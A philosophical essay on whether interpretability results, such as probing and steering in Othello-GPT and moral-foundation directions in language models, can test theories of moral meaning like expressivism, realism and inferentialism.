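An accurate probe doesn't establish whether the model uses the board. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, point out that a powerful enough probe could recover the list of moves from the activations, learn the rules of Othello during training, and compute the board itself. A linear probe is too simple to do much of that. To test whether the model uses the board, Nanda and colleagues added the "mine" direction for one square to the activations, so that an opponent's disc would count as the player's own. They then compared the moves the model ranked highest with the legal moves on the altered board, and found an average of 0.10 mistakes per position, against 2.72 without the edit. When they erased a disc instead, the averages were 0.02 and 2.73.

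These edits also show that the state can be wrong. An edited state no longer matches the moves in the game, and the model proposes moves that are legal only on the false board. Li and colleagues also created boards that no legal game could reach. The model still made 0.06 mistakes per position, compared with 2.59 without the edit, so it can't have been recalling similar games.

This evidence doesn't quite meet Harding's own test for misrepresentation. The test is to take one of the model's rare illegal moves, look for a square that the model has wrong, and see whether correcting that square makes the move legal. Planting errors shows that false board states lead to bad moves, but not that they cause the illegal moves the model makes without planted errors, which are about one in 10,000 predictions.

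The mechanism is also messier than these results suggest. Nanda and colleagues found that from about the thirtieth move on, the model often settles on the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where the full board becomes readable. This departs from the usual account, summarised in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), in which the model first updates its board and then uses it to predict legal moves. Editing the board late in the game still changed the model's moves as expected, with 0.112 mistakes per position, so it may use more than one method in parallel. According to Millière and Buckner, later research suggests a "bag of heuristics" made up of many local rules that sometimes conflict. The board state still meets Harding's criteria, because none of them requires a tidy mechanism.

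An internal state is world-tracking if it varies with some property of the situation the text describes, the model uses it because it varies this way, and it can be wrong. The "world" can be very simple. Othello-GPT, for example, tracks a game described by a list of moves, whether or not anyone played it.

### Entering language, moving within it and leaving it

An Othello square has a narrow job, since its state matters only for which moves are legal. "Wrong" has consequences of many kinds. If Ben is right about the gossip, Ana may owe someone an apology, Ben may resent her, and she has a reason to keep quiet. Sellars (1954), in *Some Reflections on Language Games*, compared using a language to playing a game and distinguished three kinds of step:

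- From observation to claim: Jacques sees an orange pencil and says that it is orange.
- From claim to claim: he concludes that its colour is between red and yellow.
- From claim to action: he says to himself that he must raise his hand, and raises it.

Sellars counts only steps from one claim to another as inferences. He thinks that knowing a language also includes the steps that begin or end outside it. The rules of chess don't cover when to set up the board, but part of knowing English is being able to say "This is red" when something red is in view.

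Inference alone would also be of little practical use. A person can infer "There is fire nearby" from "Here is smoke" and still do nothing. Sellars argued that a language guides conduct only if it has words for actions and inferences that lead to statements about them, such as the inference from "There is fire over there" to "Going over there is going into the fire".

A state is inference-licensing if its role is to allow or block further conclusions, attitudes and actions. A researcher might find a state that makes the model continue as a speaker committed to a claim ought to. For instance, after calling the gossip wrong, the model would go on to say that an apology is due. The researcher will never find the commitment itself among the model's activations, because commitments, as inferentialists describe them, are public standings.

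Sellars proposed a way that behaviour could follow a pattern like this without anyone having the pattern in mind. A bee returning from a clover field makes each turn because of where that turn fits in a dance, although the bee has no conception of the dance. Natural selection favoured bees whose wiring produces the whole pattern. Sellars thought that people could learn to infer in a similar way, partly through rewards for completing patterns with gaps in them. Developers train models to predict text in much the same way. Millière and Buckner think it remains unclear whether the correlations a model learns from this training amount to inferential roles or only simulate them, without the norms about what one ought to infer. Intervening on a model's internal states can't settle that question, but it lets researchers compare the conclusions and actions that a state causes with those that the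 corresponding moral word licenses among people.

### Observation and action in a system that handles text

A text-only model doesn't see objects or perform physical actions. Its closest equivalent to observing a situation is reading a description that contains no moral judgment. For example, "He read her diary while she was in the shower" can lead a model to produce "That was wrong", much as seeing him with the diary might lead a person to the same judgment.

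Text-trained models build states that follow the situation described, including parts of it that no sentence mentions. In *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, Li, Nye and Andreas (2021) studied two older models that they had trained further on text-based games. In one game, a chest contains only a key, and the next sentence is "You pick up the key." The chest is now empty, though no sentence states this. Probes got every tested fact right for 95% to 97% of objects and pairs of objects, against 82% for a baseline with no language model, but they got the whole situation right only about half the time. Editing the states changed the models' output in predictable ways.

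Sellars would not have counted a response to a description as an observation of the thing described. In his chess example, a player who looks at the board and says "My king is in check" must be responding to the arrangement of the pieces. Someone who reads a description of the board and concludes "check" has inferred one claim from another. By that standard, a text-only model never observes the situation, and Sellars seems right about this. A text-only experiment can therefore show only that a state tracks situations as described, and the descriptions may be false or invented.

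Sellars also noticed that the same thing can be a claim in one setting and only a stimulus in another. If a pupil sings the word "red", the singing teacher may hear only a flat note. A model can likewise respond to what a sentence reports, such as harm, or to features of the sentence itself, such as its length or harsh tone. The tone is closer to something the model observes than the harm is, because the tone is present in the text, which only reports the harm.

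Researchers also need a substitute for action. If a user asks for a threatening letter, a model that replies "You shouldn't send that" has made a claim, but it has acted only if it leaves the letter unwritten. Researchers should therefore judge whether a model refused by whether it wrote the letter. A reply that begins "I can't help with that" and then supplies the letter is not a refusal. The difference is clearer when developers connect a model to tools, because researchers can check whether it sent an e-mail.

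### Four versions of a case

An invented example shows how a researcher could test for both roles. Tom sells his car to a neighbour. In the harmful version, he knows that the brakes are failing and the neighbour breaks a leg in a crash. In the harmless one, he has just fitted new brakes and the neighbour drives the car safely for years. The neutral wording is "Tom sold his car to a neighbour." The condemning wording is "Tom shamelessly palmed his car off on a trusting neighbour." Crossing the facts with the wording gives four texts. Suppose that a researcher has found two directions in a model, each of which looks like a "wrongness" direction, and reads both on every text:

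| Facts | Wording | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | Condemning | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Harm | Neutral | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| No harm | Condemning | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| No harm | Neutral | 0.1 | 0.1 |

State A averages 0.85 with harm and 0.15 without it, a difference of 0.70. Its average differs by only 0.10 between condemning and neutral wording, so it follows whether there is harm rather than how the text is worded. State B follows the wording, since its average differs by 0.70 between the two wordings and by only 0.10 with and without harm.

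The states agree on the rows where harsh words describe harmful acts and neutral words describe harmless ones. People mostly write that way, so a researcher who labels ordinary texts as "wrong" or "fine" could find either state and get an excellent probe score either way. Even state A responds slightly to the wording, which may be sensible, since someone's saying that Tom "palmed off" his car is some evidence that he was hiding something.

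The next step is to raise each state while the model reads the harmless, neutral text, and to record three things. Does the model blame Tom? Does it advise him to compensate the neighbour? Does it refuse to write an advertisement for his next car? Blame and advice are further claims, while a refusal is an action. The results might look like this, as probabilities:

| Intervention | Blame | Advice to compensate | Refusal |
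|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Raise state A | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Raise state B | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.25 |
| Push as far along a random direction | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

Both states now appear to represent wrongness, since raising either makes the model treat Tom as a wrongdoer. A researcher who only ran steering experiments would have no reason to prefer A to B. In ordinary use the two would differ greatly, because with state B anyone could get the model to refuse Tom by describing him nastily enough.

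The results could have been different. Raising state A might have changed none of the three outputs. The model would then either carry information about harm without using it here, or rely on a copy of it elsewhere. Raising state B might have produced only harsher prose.

The researcher should also vary the rest of the story before concluding that either state licenses blame. For example, the text could add that Tom had a mechanic inspect the car that morning and had every reason to trust the result. People generally blame someone less in such a case, even if the sale went badly. If raising the state still adds as much blame as before, the direction may simply promote the word "blame", much as "Curiosity killed the" promotes "cat" in Millière and Buckner's example of a mere association.

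The dispute about misrepresentation matters for the harmless text with condemning wording, where State B reads 0.8. That reading is wrong if B's function is to track harm, but right if its function is to track tone. Harding's test gives a partial answer. To show that B misrepresents harm, a researcher would have to lower the reading to match the facts without changing the model's information about tone. That will be impossible if lowering B also makes the tone probes read "neutral". State A could pass this test on a text where it is wrong about the harm.

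### Most useful states do both

A moral state can both track the world and license inferences, as the states for many ordinary concepts do. A state for "poisonous", for example, should be high for death caps and low for chanterelles, and it should also lead the model to warn people about death caps and leave them out of recipes. Nobody would say that the state meant "poisonous" if it responded to mushrooms at random, or if the model reliably identified death caps and then offered a recipe for them.

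"Checkmate" works the same way. Whether a position is checkmate depends entirely on where the pieces stand, but someone who recognised every checkmate and kept moving pieces afterwards would not understand the word. Sellars's chess player makes all three kinds of step when he sees that a bishop has his king in check, concludes that he should put a pawn in between, and moves the pawn.

Harding's criteria already allow for states that track the world and states that license inferences. Her use criterion concerns a state's downstream effects, and she intended the three criteria to suit theories on which a state's content depends on what produces it, what uses it, or its role among other concepts. Licensing adds detail about which conclusions and actions the state should lead to.

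It is therefore more useful to ask what regulates a moral state and what the state drives than to ask whether it tracks the world or licenses inferences. The two need to be measured separately because one answer doesn't settle the other, as states A and B show. Harm, tone or the opinions of the people who rated the model's answers might regulate the state, and the state might drive blame, advice, refusal or only the choice of words.

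Even a state that mostly tracks the world probably licenses some inferences, which weakens the objection that the old question is still the right one for states with only one of the roles. The state for the colour of Tom's car is about as pure a case of tracking as a model is likely to contain. It changes if the text makes the car blue instead of red, and amplifying it changes the answer to "What colour was the car?" but not the model's judgments of blame, its advice or its refusals. It still licenses the inference that a car that is red all over isn't blue. A state with no downstream effects would fail the use criterion and so would not count as world-tracking.

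Suppose a developer instructs the model never to help with used cars. The model now has a state that is a pure licence, because it leads to refusals whatever Tom did and however anyone describes him. Artificially activating this state without the instruction would produce refusals but no blame. The state can't be wrong about Tom, but it results from the instruction, and the model could be wrong about what the instruction says, for example by misreading "used cars" as "cars".

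Both of these states would give the same reading on all four texts about Tom, so a researcher who looked only at those readings would dismiss both as irrelevant to the case. The researcher would be right about the colour of the car but wrong about the other state, which determines whether Tom gets his advertisement.

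## Whether theories of moral language predict anything about a model's internals

Suppose a researcher fully understands the state behind a model's verdict on Tom, and finds that harm regulates this state and that the state drives blame and refusals. Boyd, Blackburn and Chrisman could all accept her results and keep their views, because their theories are about what people mean by moral words. Her results bear on those theories only if further premises connect human meaning to a machine's activations, and most of the dispute is about these premises.

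### An argument from desires to activations

The connection looks simplest for expressivism:

1. To judge an act wrong is to be in a desire-like state.
2. Desire-like states and ordinary beliefs have different functions.
3. States with different functions differ in what brings them about or in what they bring about.
4. Interventions on a model's activations reveal what brings its states about and what they bring about.
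5. So interventions on a model can show whether expressivism is true.

Philosophers have already tried to settle metaethical questions with evidence about people. Pölzler found that the existing empirical arguments about moral realism are limited in several ways and that some are unsound, though he thinks the sciences could still contribute to the debate in principle.

Expressivists such as Gibbard and Blackburn would accept the first premise, at least as a rough statement of their psychology. The second premise is true but easy to misapply. On the simplest picture, a moral judgement motivates action by itself, while a factual belief does so only together with a desire. Brown objects that many moral beliefs don't fit this picture, including beliefs about what other people should do and conditional beliefs. For example, someone may give up dairy partly because she believes that if killing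 animals for food is wrong, then so is supporting industries that rely on it. Brown's broader "directive" role fits these cases because it covers feelings and attitudes as well as actions. A researcher who checks only whether a state produces refusals is therefore testing a cruder expressivism than the one Brown describes.

The third premise holds if a state's function is simply what it does. But "function" can also mean what a state is supposed to do, which it may do badly. Direction of fit involves this second sense, because it concerns whether the state or the world is at fault when they don't match. A state's causes and effects are then evidence about its function, but someone still has to specify which effects are part of that function. The fourth premise is true within limits, because models store information redundantly and forcing an activation may cause effects that never occur in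 ordinary use.

The largest gap in the argument comes just before the conclusion, where nothing connects the first premise, which is about people, to the fourth, which is about a model. A bridge assumption would connect them by linking a theory of moral meaning to a prediction about a model's internal states. For expressivism, the assumption might be that any model that uses "wrong" competently has an internal state with the same function as the attitude people express with the word.

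Let T be the theory, B the bridge assumption and R the predicted result. The theory and the bridge together imply the result:

(T and B) → R

If R fails to appear, it follows only that T or B is false. How much T suffers depends on how credible B was beforehand. Suppose someone gives T a probability of 0.5 and B a probability of b, treats the two as independent, and expects R half the time unless both are true. By Bayes' rule, the probability of the theory after a failed prediction is

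(1 − b) / (2 − b)

If b is 0.9, the probability of expressivism falls from 0.5 to about 0.09. If b is 0.3, it falls only to about 0.41, and the sensible response is mostly to doubt the bridge. A philosopher can therefore reasonably change their view very little in response to a striking result in a model.

### What realists and error theorists can agree on

If Ben believes that repeating a piece of gossip is wrong, a moral realist and an error theorist can agree on a complete description of his psychology, including what caused the belief and what it will lead him to do. They disagree about whether anything is wrong, and neither facts about Ben's psychology nor facts about a model's activations settle that.

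A naturalist in Boyd's style and an error theorist like Mackie could agree about what regulates the use of "wrong". Suppose harm regulates it in both people and models. The naturalist would take this as evidence about what wrongness is. Mackie could accept the finding but reply that harm has no demand for action built into it, so it can't be the property that speakers purport to describe.

The best reply is to narrow the question to whether moral judgement works by representing. *Solving the problem of creeping minimalism* (Simpson, 2017) argues that the proper rival of expressivism is representationalism, the view that the best explanation of moral thought and talk treats them as representing something. Error theorists accept this view, as realists typically do, so the argument from desires to activations can leave aside whether there are moral facts.

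This seems right, except that Boyd's realism includes causal claims, so evidence can count against it. His account of how "good" refers to goodness would fail if nothing but local opinion had ever regulated people's use of the word. But that would be a fact about people and their history, and a model trained on their writing could supply only indirect evidence for it.

### Creeping minimalism

Narrowing the target to representation raises a problem, because many expressivists now say that moral judgements represent too. They are minimalists about representation, as Blackburn is about truth and belief. On their view, a sentence represents the world if its meaning can be stated with a "that"-clause. "Stealing is bad" means that stealing is bad, so it represents stealing as bad. Simpson reports that Blackburn went through the three theses Boyd used to define moral realism and wrote, "I agree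 to all these claims."

In 2004 the philosopher James Dreier named this the problem of creeping minimalism. The two camps come to share each notion that once separated them (truth, fact, belief, representation), until it is hard to say what they disagree about. Realists may answer that they mean something more substantial by "truth" than Blackburn does. But many minimalists deny that there is any more substantial notion, so they can't accept this way of distinguishing the camps.

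Dreier's own answer was to look at how realists and expressivists explain what having a moral belief consists in. Both can say that Judith believes knowledge is intrinsically good, and that her belief represents knowledge as good. On Dreier's account, a realist has to mention goodness when explaining what having that belief consists in, whereas an expressivist can explain it by mentioning only Judith's attitudes and what they do.

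Simpson thinks this is nearly right but asks too much of representationalists. Error theorists explain Judith's belief as a representation without supposing that anything is good. The astronomer Le Verrier had beliefs about Vulcan, a planet that doesn't exist, and nobody would explain those beliefs as attitudes of approval. Simpson therefore draws the line at whether representation, or anything it might reduce to, helps explain moral meaning. He contrasts two orders of explanation for a word w such as "good". With arrows running from what explains to what it explains, they are:

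- one kind of representationalist: w tracks goodness → w represents things as good → w means good;
- the expressivist: sentences with w express attitudes → w means good → w represents things as good.

This is awkward for interpretability, because both camps can accept that a moral state tracks something. Suppose a state in a model tracks harm regardless of how a story is worded. Blackburn can say that harming people is wrong, which on his view is a moral claim expressing an attitude, and conclude that the state tracks wrongness. Christine Tiefensee pressed this point in the work that Simpson discusses. Simpson grants it but replies that the expressivist still denies that the tracking explains what "wrong" means.

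A researcher might reply that explanations imply what would happen if things were different. She could cut a state's link to harm while leaving intact its influence on blame, advice and choice. If the state gets its content from tracking harm, it should no longer be a thought that something is wrong. If it gets its content from its practical role, it is still such a thought, but mistaken about which acts are wrong. Interventions might produce this condition, and it would help to test, for instance, whether the altered model treats a user who condemns a harmful act as disagreeing with it or as talking about something else.

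That reply recovers part of the original argument. The experiment would show which links the model's moral competence depends on. But the philosophers were arguing about whether the leftover state still counts as thinking that something is wrong, and the activations alone can't tell us that. Many realists would also object to locating the dispute here at all, since they see themselves as defending a claim about what exists as well as one about what explains meaning.

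### Commitments outside the speaker

Inferentialism is hard to turn into a prediction about a model's internals, because the commitments it describes are public standings. Chrisman says that a chess teacher who tells a novice to open some lines has such a commitment "whether or not the commitment has psychological reality as a belief". He also distinguishes affirming that some facts support an action from being disposed to infer the action from those facts. A lazy teacher might affirm the support but never draw the inference when playing.

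If the meaning of "wrong" consists of commitments about what a speaker ought to infer from it, as inferentialists hold, then the internals of any one speaker may not bear on that meaning. A researcher could map every causal link that runs from "wrong" in a model and learn what the model does infer, but this would not show what it ought to infer. If an expected link were missing, the model would be failing to follow the norm, and the norm would still hold.

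Chrisman provides the start of a reply. He says that the practice presupposes speakers with various psychological capacities and tendencies, and that inferentialists can draw on research into what underlies their responsibilities and entitlements. To take part in the practice, a speaker must have something in them that roughly tracks what "wrong" follows from and what follows from it. This gives inferentialism the bridge assumption that a speaker who copes well with the practice has internal states whose causal links roughly match the practice's rules. In one respect, a model is a better subject for this than a single person, because it learned from the writing of many speakers, whose individual lapses should partly cancel out, though it would also learn the lapses they share.

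Brown's challenge makes this link harder to use as a test between theories. If he is right that inferentialists also need a directive psychology, they should expect much the same states inside a speaker as expressivists do. Intervening on a trained model cannot show whether public rules explain those states or the states explain the rules.

Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, draws a stricter conclusion from the same tradition. He writes that language models "generate candidate moves in the inferential game; humans determine their normative standing." Suppose a model writes that Ana owes her colleague an apology. The sentence becomes a reason, or a mistake, when Ana or Ben treats it as one. To undertake a commitment, a speaker must be in a position where others can challenge and sanction it and where it bears the consequences. Fenoglio calls this criterion positional and says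 that no behavioural evidence could satisfy it. In his view, more capable models would make errors about this more serious but would not change this division of roles. He leaves open whether future institutions could give an artificial system such a position.

This is quite plausible as an account of responsibility. If Ana apologises on the model's advice and makes things worse, she can't hold the model responsible in the way she could hold Ben responsible. But the model's internals may still matter to moral meaning, because something has to explain why its sentences are such good candidates for moral moves, such as why it suggests an apology after a betrayal but not after a favour. Even on Fenoglio's view, interpretability can study how a model produces these moves, though not their standing.

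### Human theories and systems that learned from human text

Philosophers developed all of these theories for human speakers. Ben can feel guilty, wants to be liked at work and will meet Ana again tomorrow. A theory of what he means by "wrong" may not apply to a system trained only on text that people like him wrote. Lu (2026), in *Meta-ethics and AI*, argues that many familiar versions of metaethical theories, including cognitivism and non-cognitivism, may not transfer to AI without substantial revision. Lu also argues that current language models do no moral reasoning, because they predict the next token and can't derive the moral principles they should live by.

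The denial that models can reason is weaker than the warning. Lu sets out functional conditions for an AI to have its own ethics, which concern what a system can do rather than how it does it. By that standard, predicting tokens doesn't rule out reasoning, and settling the question would require testing whether a model can derive and revise principles.

Functional definitions also help answer the warning. If expressivists define disapproval by its effects on choice, blame and further judgement, then a system without feelings could have a state with that role. Expressivists may not want to call that state disapproval, but the prediction about activations would be the same.

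One theory can yield opposite predictions about a model's internals, depending on how training passes a word's meaning to the model. Suppose expressivists are right that people use "wrong" to express disapproval. A base model has to predict what such writers will say next, and it could do so by representing their disapproval without sharing it. That state would be like a belief about the writer's attitude. Tuning the model to give advice and refuse requests might then produce a different state, one that directs the model's own behaviour. Expressivism about human language is compatible with either outcome. A researcher who finds a purely descriptive state in a base model therefore has no evidence against expressivism, unless she has also argued that the model would share its writers' attitudes as well as predict them.

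### The argument from language models to inferentialism

Some philosophers argue in the other direction and take the success of language models as support for a theory of meaning. Arai and Tsugawa (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, make the case for Brandom's inferentialism. In outline:

1. A text-only model has no perceptual contact with things. Only training text, human feedback and conversation connect it to the world, and people can alter all of these at will.
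2. Its sentences are nonetheless meaningful.
3. So their meaning doesn't come from representing the world.
4. What such a model does acquire is a mass of inferences in ordinary use, such as the step from "A is an apple" to "A is a fruit", which nobody programmed into it as rules of logic.
5. Raters also mark its answers as better or worse, which works as a kind of sanction and gives it a standard of correctness.
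6. Inferentialism, which explains meaning by inferences and norms, therefore suits language models better than theories based on truth or reference.

To support the third step, Arai and Tsugawa imagine replacing every "Apples are red" in the training text with "Apples are rainbow-colored." The model would probably come to "believe" the new sentence, so there is no guarantee that the model represents the world.

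That step doesn't follow, because many people know Paris only from books and conversation, yet their word "Paris" still refers to the city. According to *Making AI Intelligible* (2024), examining only the speaker of "John is in Paris" won't reveal what "Paris" is about, because the history of the name's use determines that.

 The speaker in *Making AI Intelligible* may even be badly wrong about what she is naming.

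*Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (Mandelkern and Linzen, 2023) applies this point to models. In its example, Luke has read only one sentence about the mathematician Peano, which falsely credits him with Gödel's proof that arithmetic is incomplete. When Luke repeats the sentence in a text message, he says something false about Peano, even though the only substantial thing he believes about Peano is true of Gödel instead. If ants happened to leave tracks in the sand that formed the same sentence, the tracks wouldn't refer to anyone. Luke's use of the name refers to Peano because he belongs to a community whose use of it goes back to Peano. A model's training text has the same kind of history, so the model's lack of contact with things doesn't show that its words fail to refer.

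The apple example even undermines the point it is meant to support. A person who grew up with the altered books would be misled about apples. We can call their new belief a distortion, rather than a true belief about something else, only if we assume that "apples" still refers to apples.

Mandelkern and Linzen add that inferences can't fix reference by themselves. In Hilary Putnam's thought experiment, the rivers of Twin Earth contain a liquid that looks and behaves like water but is chemically different. Before anyone knows chemistry, people on both planets draw the same inferences with "water", yet they refer to different liquids. Whether a model's words refer depends on whether the model belongs to the relevant linguistic community. Mandelkern and Linzen find the usual reasons for excluding models unconvincing, but they don't claim to have proved that models' words refer.

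Arai and Tsugawa acknowledge that Brandom's theory deals with whole propositions, while a model computes with continuous lists of numbers, and that it is unclear whether a model uses concepts in his sense. Perhaps most damagingly, they concede in a footnote that text-only models may fit "hyper-inferentialism", which leaves perception out, but not the "strong" inferentialism that Brandom holds. They don't think this affects their analysis, but it seems to limit the conclusion, since evidence from text-only models would then favour a theory that Brandom doesn't accept.

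The success of language models shows that text contains enough information to learn many inferences, including moral ones. Realists, expressivists and inferentialists can all accept this and still disagree about what gave the text its meaning.

The "Paris" reply does not help moral realists either. The history of "Paris" leads back to a city, but the theories disagree about whether the history of "wrong" leads back to a property or only to people's attitudes and demands. And if history fixes reference, two models with identical activations could mean different things by "wrong", because different properties could have regulated the word among the people they learned from. So realists need a bridge assumption as much as defenders of the other theories do.

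### Predictions with their bridge assumptions attached

The assumptions that connect these theories to a model's internals are not equally plausible. The inferentialist's is the most plausible, because a model that made serious mistakes about what follows from calling an act "wrong" would predict text poorly. The naturalist's is less plausible, since a model could learn to rely on an act's reputation, or the tone in which people describe it, and still predict most text well. The expressivist's is weakest for base models, which need only predict other people's attitudes, and somewhat stronger after tuning.

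Several of the predictions can also be true together, because one state can track harm, direct choices and license demands for an apology. Experiments are therefore better suited to ruling out a theory combined with a particular bridge assumption than to showing which theory is correct. Comparing moral states with factual beliefs and with approval bears mainly on the expressivist rows. Placing moral words inside longer sentences tests whether a state keeps its role when the moral claim isn't being asserted.

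| Theory | Bridge assumption | Prediction about internals | Result that would count against the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boyd's naturalism | Learning from text passes on the property that regulates people's use of the word | A state that follows this property, with wording and reported opinion held fixed, and feeds the model's use of "wrong" | Every state that feeds "wrong" follows tone or reported opinion instead |
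| Non-naturalism | People form moral beliefs by responding to an act's natural features, and a competent model does likewise | A belief-like state that responds to those features, with no separate causal trace of wrongness itself | The state directs choices without working like the model's factual states; no result bears on the extra property |
| Error theory | The same as for non-naturalism | The same as for non-naturalism | The same; no result bears on whether anything is wrong |
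| Expressivism, including quasi-realism | A competent model has a state with the function of the attitude that people express | Changing the state changes choices, blame and related attitudes, without help from a separate goal | The state changes verdicts, but affects choices only when a separate goal is present |
| Expressivism, with a different bridge | A model predicts its writers' attitudes without sharing them | A descriptive state that follows the disapproval of whoever is speaking | The state stays the same when the speaker's attitude changes |
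| Chrisman's inferentialism | A speaker who copes with the practice has states whose links roughly match its rules | Changing the state shifts a whole pattern of conclusions and permissions, and new facts can cancel the shift | The state promotes the word "wrong" and leaves the conclusions alone |
| Incurvati and Schlöder's inferential expressivism | The rules linking "wrong" and disapproval appear as causal links in a competent model | Raising assent to "wrong" raises disapproval, and the reverse | Either one changes freely while the other stays put |

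## Care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity as directions in activation space

All of these predictions refer to a single state behind a model's use of "wrong", but there may be several. Ben might object to the gossip because it will hurt his colleague, or because repeating it betrays her confidence. A model could represent both objections along a single direction for wrongness, or it could have one direction for cruelty and another for disloyalty. Psychologists have long disagreed about whether human moral judgement has one dimension or several. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) and *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) study the same question in the activations of language models.

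### One kind of wrong or several

Moral Foundations Theory, which the psychologists Jonathan Haidt and Jesse Graham helped develop, sorts moral concerns into five foundations:

- Care: protecting the vulnerable from harm.
- Fairness: cooperating without cheating.
- Loyalty: standing by one's group.
- Authority: respecting legitimate rank and tradition.
- Sanctity, or purity: avoiding what degrades or contaminates.

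A later version of the theory adds liberty, a concern about oppression. The theory also predicts two clusters. Care and fairness are "individualizing" because they protect individuals, while loyalty, authority and sanctity are "binding" because they hold groups together. *Steering LLMs' Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30* (Andersen and Dichas, 2026) uses a Norwegian survey as a benchmark, and the survey results fit this prediction well. Among 1,282 respondents, care and fairness scores correlated at 0.61, and the binding foundations correlated with one another at 0.64 to 0.67. Correlations between the two clusters were only 0.08 to 0.37.

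The main rival to moral foundations theory is Chelsea Schein and Kurt Gray's theory of dyadic morality, which holds that people condemn an act because they perceive one party harming another. On this view, someone who condemns flag-burning sees a victim, perhaps the soldiers who fought under the flag.

Wasserman, Chakroff and colleagues (2017) found that one network of brain regions represents several kinds of moral violation, but that harm and purity violations also have separate regions. Physical and psychological harm shared a region, whereas purity violations involving disease and those involving sex did not. Brain scans have so far been of limited use for language models. In *Inducing Human-like Biases in Moral Reasoning Language Models*, researchers fine-tuned BERT and two related models on people's moral judgements, on brain scans of people making such judgements, or on both. This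 did not significantly improve the match between the models' activations and the scans.

Early work on language models looked for a single dimension. In 2022 Schramowski and colleagues reported a "moral direction" in BERT. Actions people recommend lay towards one end of it, and actions they condemn lay towards the other. This result doesn't favour the harm theory, because a search for one direction can't show whether there are more.

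### Directions from one-sentence scenarios

Yu and colleagues studied the base and instruction-tuned versions of seven models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, 14 models in total. They built their directions from one-sentence scenarios, such as a girl laughing at a student who has forgotten her lines in a play. They used GPT-5-mini to expand a published set to over 200 scenarios for each foundation. On a five-point scale of wrongness, 39 people rated the published scenarios 3.45 on average and the new ones 3.31, close enough to meet the paper's criterion for equivalence.

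The care direction at a given layer is the difference between the mean last-token activation for care violations and the mean for breaches of social convention, which are odd or rude without being immoral. This is a better contrast than moral against neutral text because somebody breaks a rule in both groups, so the effect of rule-breaking should largely cancel out. The paper also reports sentiment scores for the wording. Loyalty scenarios were more positive than the conventional ones (+0.21 against +0.01) and authority scenarios were more negative (−0.19), so unpleasant wording alone is unlikely to explain all five directions. The acts themselves may still differ in how bad they are, so general badness could also explain the directions.

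Yu and colleagues then tested the directions on Reddit posts that people had labelled with moral foundations. They kept only posts with a single, confident label and used none of them to build the directions. For each foundation, they projected its posts and a non-moral comparison group onto the direction and computed

separation = W / σ

Here W is the Wasserstein distance, the average distance scores in one group would have to move to match the other group's distribution. Dividing by σ, the typical spread within a group, makes the distances comparable across models.

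The separation was positive in all 35 combinations of seven base models and five foundations, ranging from 0.16 to 0.71. Authority was the easiest foundation to separate (a median of 0.39) and loyalty the hardest (0.24). These effects are modest. In the median model, a randomly chosen authority post outscored a randomly chosen comparison post about 61% of the time, and a loyalty post did so 56% of the time, where chance is 50%. The directions carry over from tidy scenarios to real posts, but not strongly enough to sort posts reliably.

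The paper's choice of layers also makes the result look stronger. For each case, it reports the layer with the largest separation, chosen using the same posts, and considers only layers where the labelled posts scored higher, as expected. In the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, the labelled posts scored lower in a third of layers. The finding of 35 out of 35 therefore means that, in every base model, each direction works in at least one layer.

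Even so, base models have these directions, which means that predicting text was enough to produce them. Instruction tuning increased the separation for care by 0.35 in Llama-3.1-8B and for sanctity by 0.25 in Mistral-7B, but reduced it for all five foundations in Qwen2.5-7B, by 0.09 to 0.34. The increases are more convincing than the reductions, because Yu and colleagues measured each tuned model at the layer where its base version did best, and a score picked for being the highest will tend to fall when anything changes. The Qwen2.5 models still have lower or similar peaks after tuning when each version is measured at its own best layer, so the reduction is probably real but smaller than it looks. Tuning also made the Llama directions more consistent, cutting the share of reversed layers from 33% to 4% in the 8-billion-parameter model and from 25% to 3% in the 70-billion one.

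### Moral features and topical ones

A direction that separates care posts from other posts might respond to moral concern about suffering or just to the subject of suffering. Yu and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to look closer at the directions in four of the models. They took the ten autoencoder features most closely aligned with each foundation's direction and collected the web texts that activated those features most. GPT-5.1 described what the texts had in common, and five human reviewers corrected about 8% of its descriptions.

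Some of the features respond to morally relevant text. One in Llama responds to graphic descriptions of suffering, and two in Qwen respond to condemnations of bullying and to definitions of compassion. Many others seem to track a topic rather than a moral concept. A feature classed under authority responds to job titles such as "assistant professor", one under care to descriptions of low-calorie food, and one under fairness to the grading of medical evidence. The paper's text gives one Llama feature as its example of emotional distress, but its table describes the same feature as responding to organisational management. The search found no feature that could be confidently assigned to loyalty.

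The most strongly activating texts show only the extreme end of what a feature does. But a direction whose nearest features include ones for nutrition and job titles probably mixes moral content with topics common in moral texts.

### Steering the answers to a questionnaire

To find out whether the models use these directions, Yu and colleagues pushed the models' activations along them while the models answered the MFQ-2, a moral foundations questionnaire. They varied the strength of the push, ρ, from −0.2 to 0.2, where ρ is the push's length as a fraction of a typical activation's length at the same layer, and negative values are pushes in the opposite direction. Answers are on a scale from 1 to 5, and an item's score is the average of these numbers weighted by the probability the model gives each one.

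For each model and foundation, they fitted a straight line to the change in score at seven strengths:

change in score = kρ

In 68 of 70 cases, the line relating the score to the strength of the push sloped upwards and accounted for at least 90% of the variation. Pushing along the care direction raised the care score roughly in proportion to the push, and pushing the other way lowered it. Accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by no more than 2.25 percentage points in any of the 11 models tested, so the changes in score were not simply the result of damage to the models.

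A close linear fit doesn't show how large the effect is. The slope k was 0.41 for the base version of Llama-3.1-8B and 1.42 for the tuned one, so the strongest push moved answers by about 0.08 and 0.28 of a point. In Mistral-7B, the shifts were about 0.03 for the base version and 0.52 for the tuned one. A nearly linear response is also unsurprising, because a small enough push on any smooth system has a roughly proportional effect, and these scores involve no random sampling that would add noise. The researchers tried every layer and kept the one with the steepest acceptable slope. A random direction might well pass the same test at one of dozens of layers, and the paper reports no comparison with random directions for steering.

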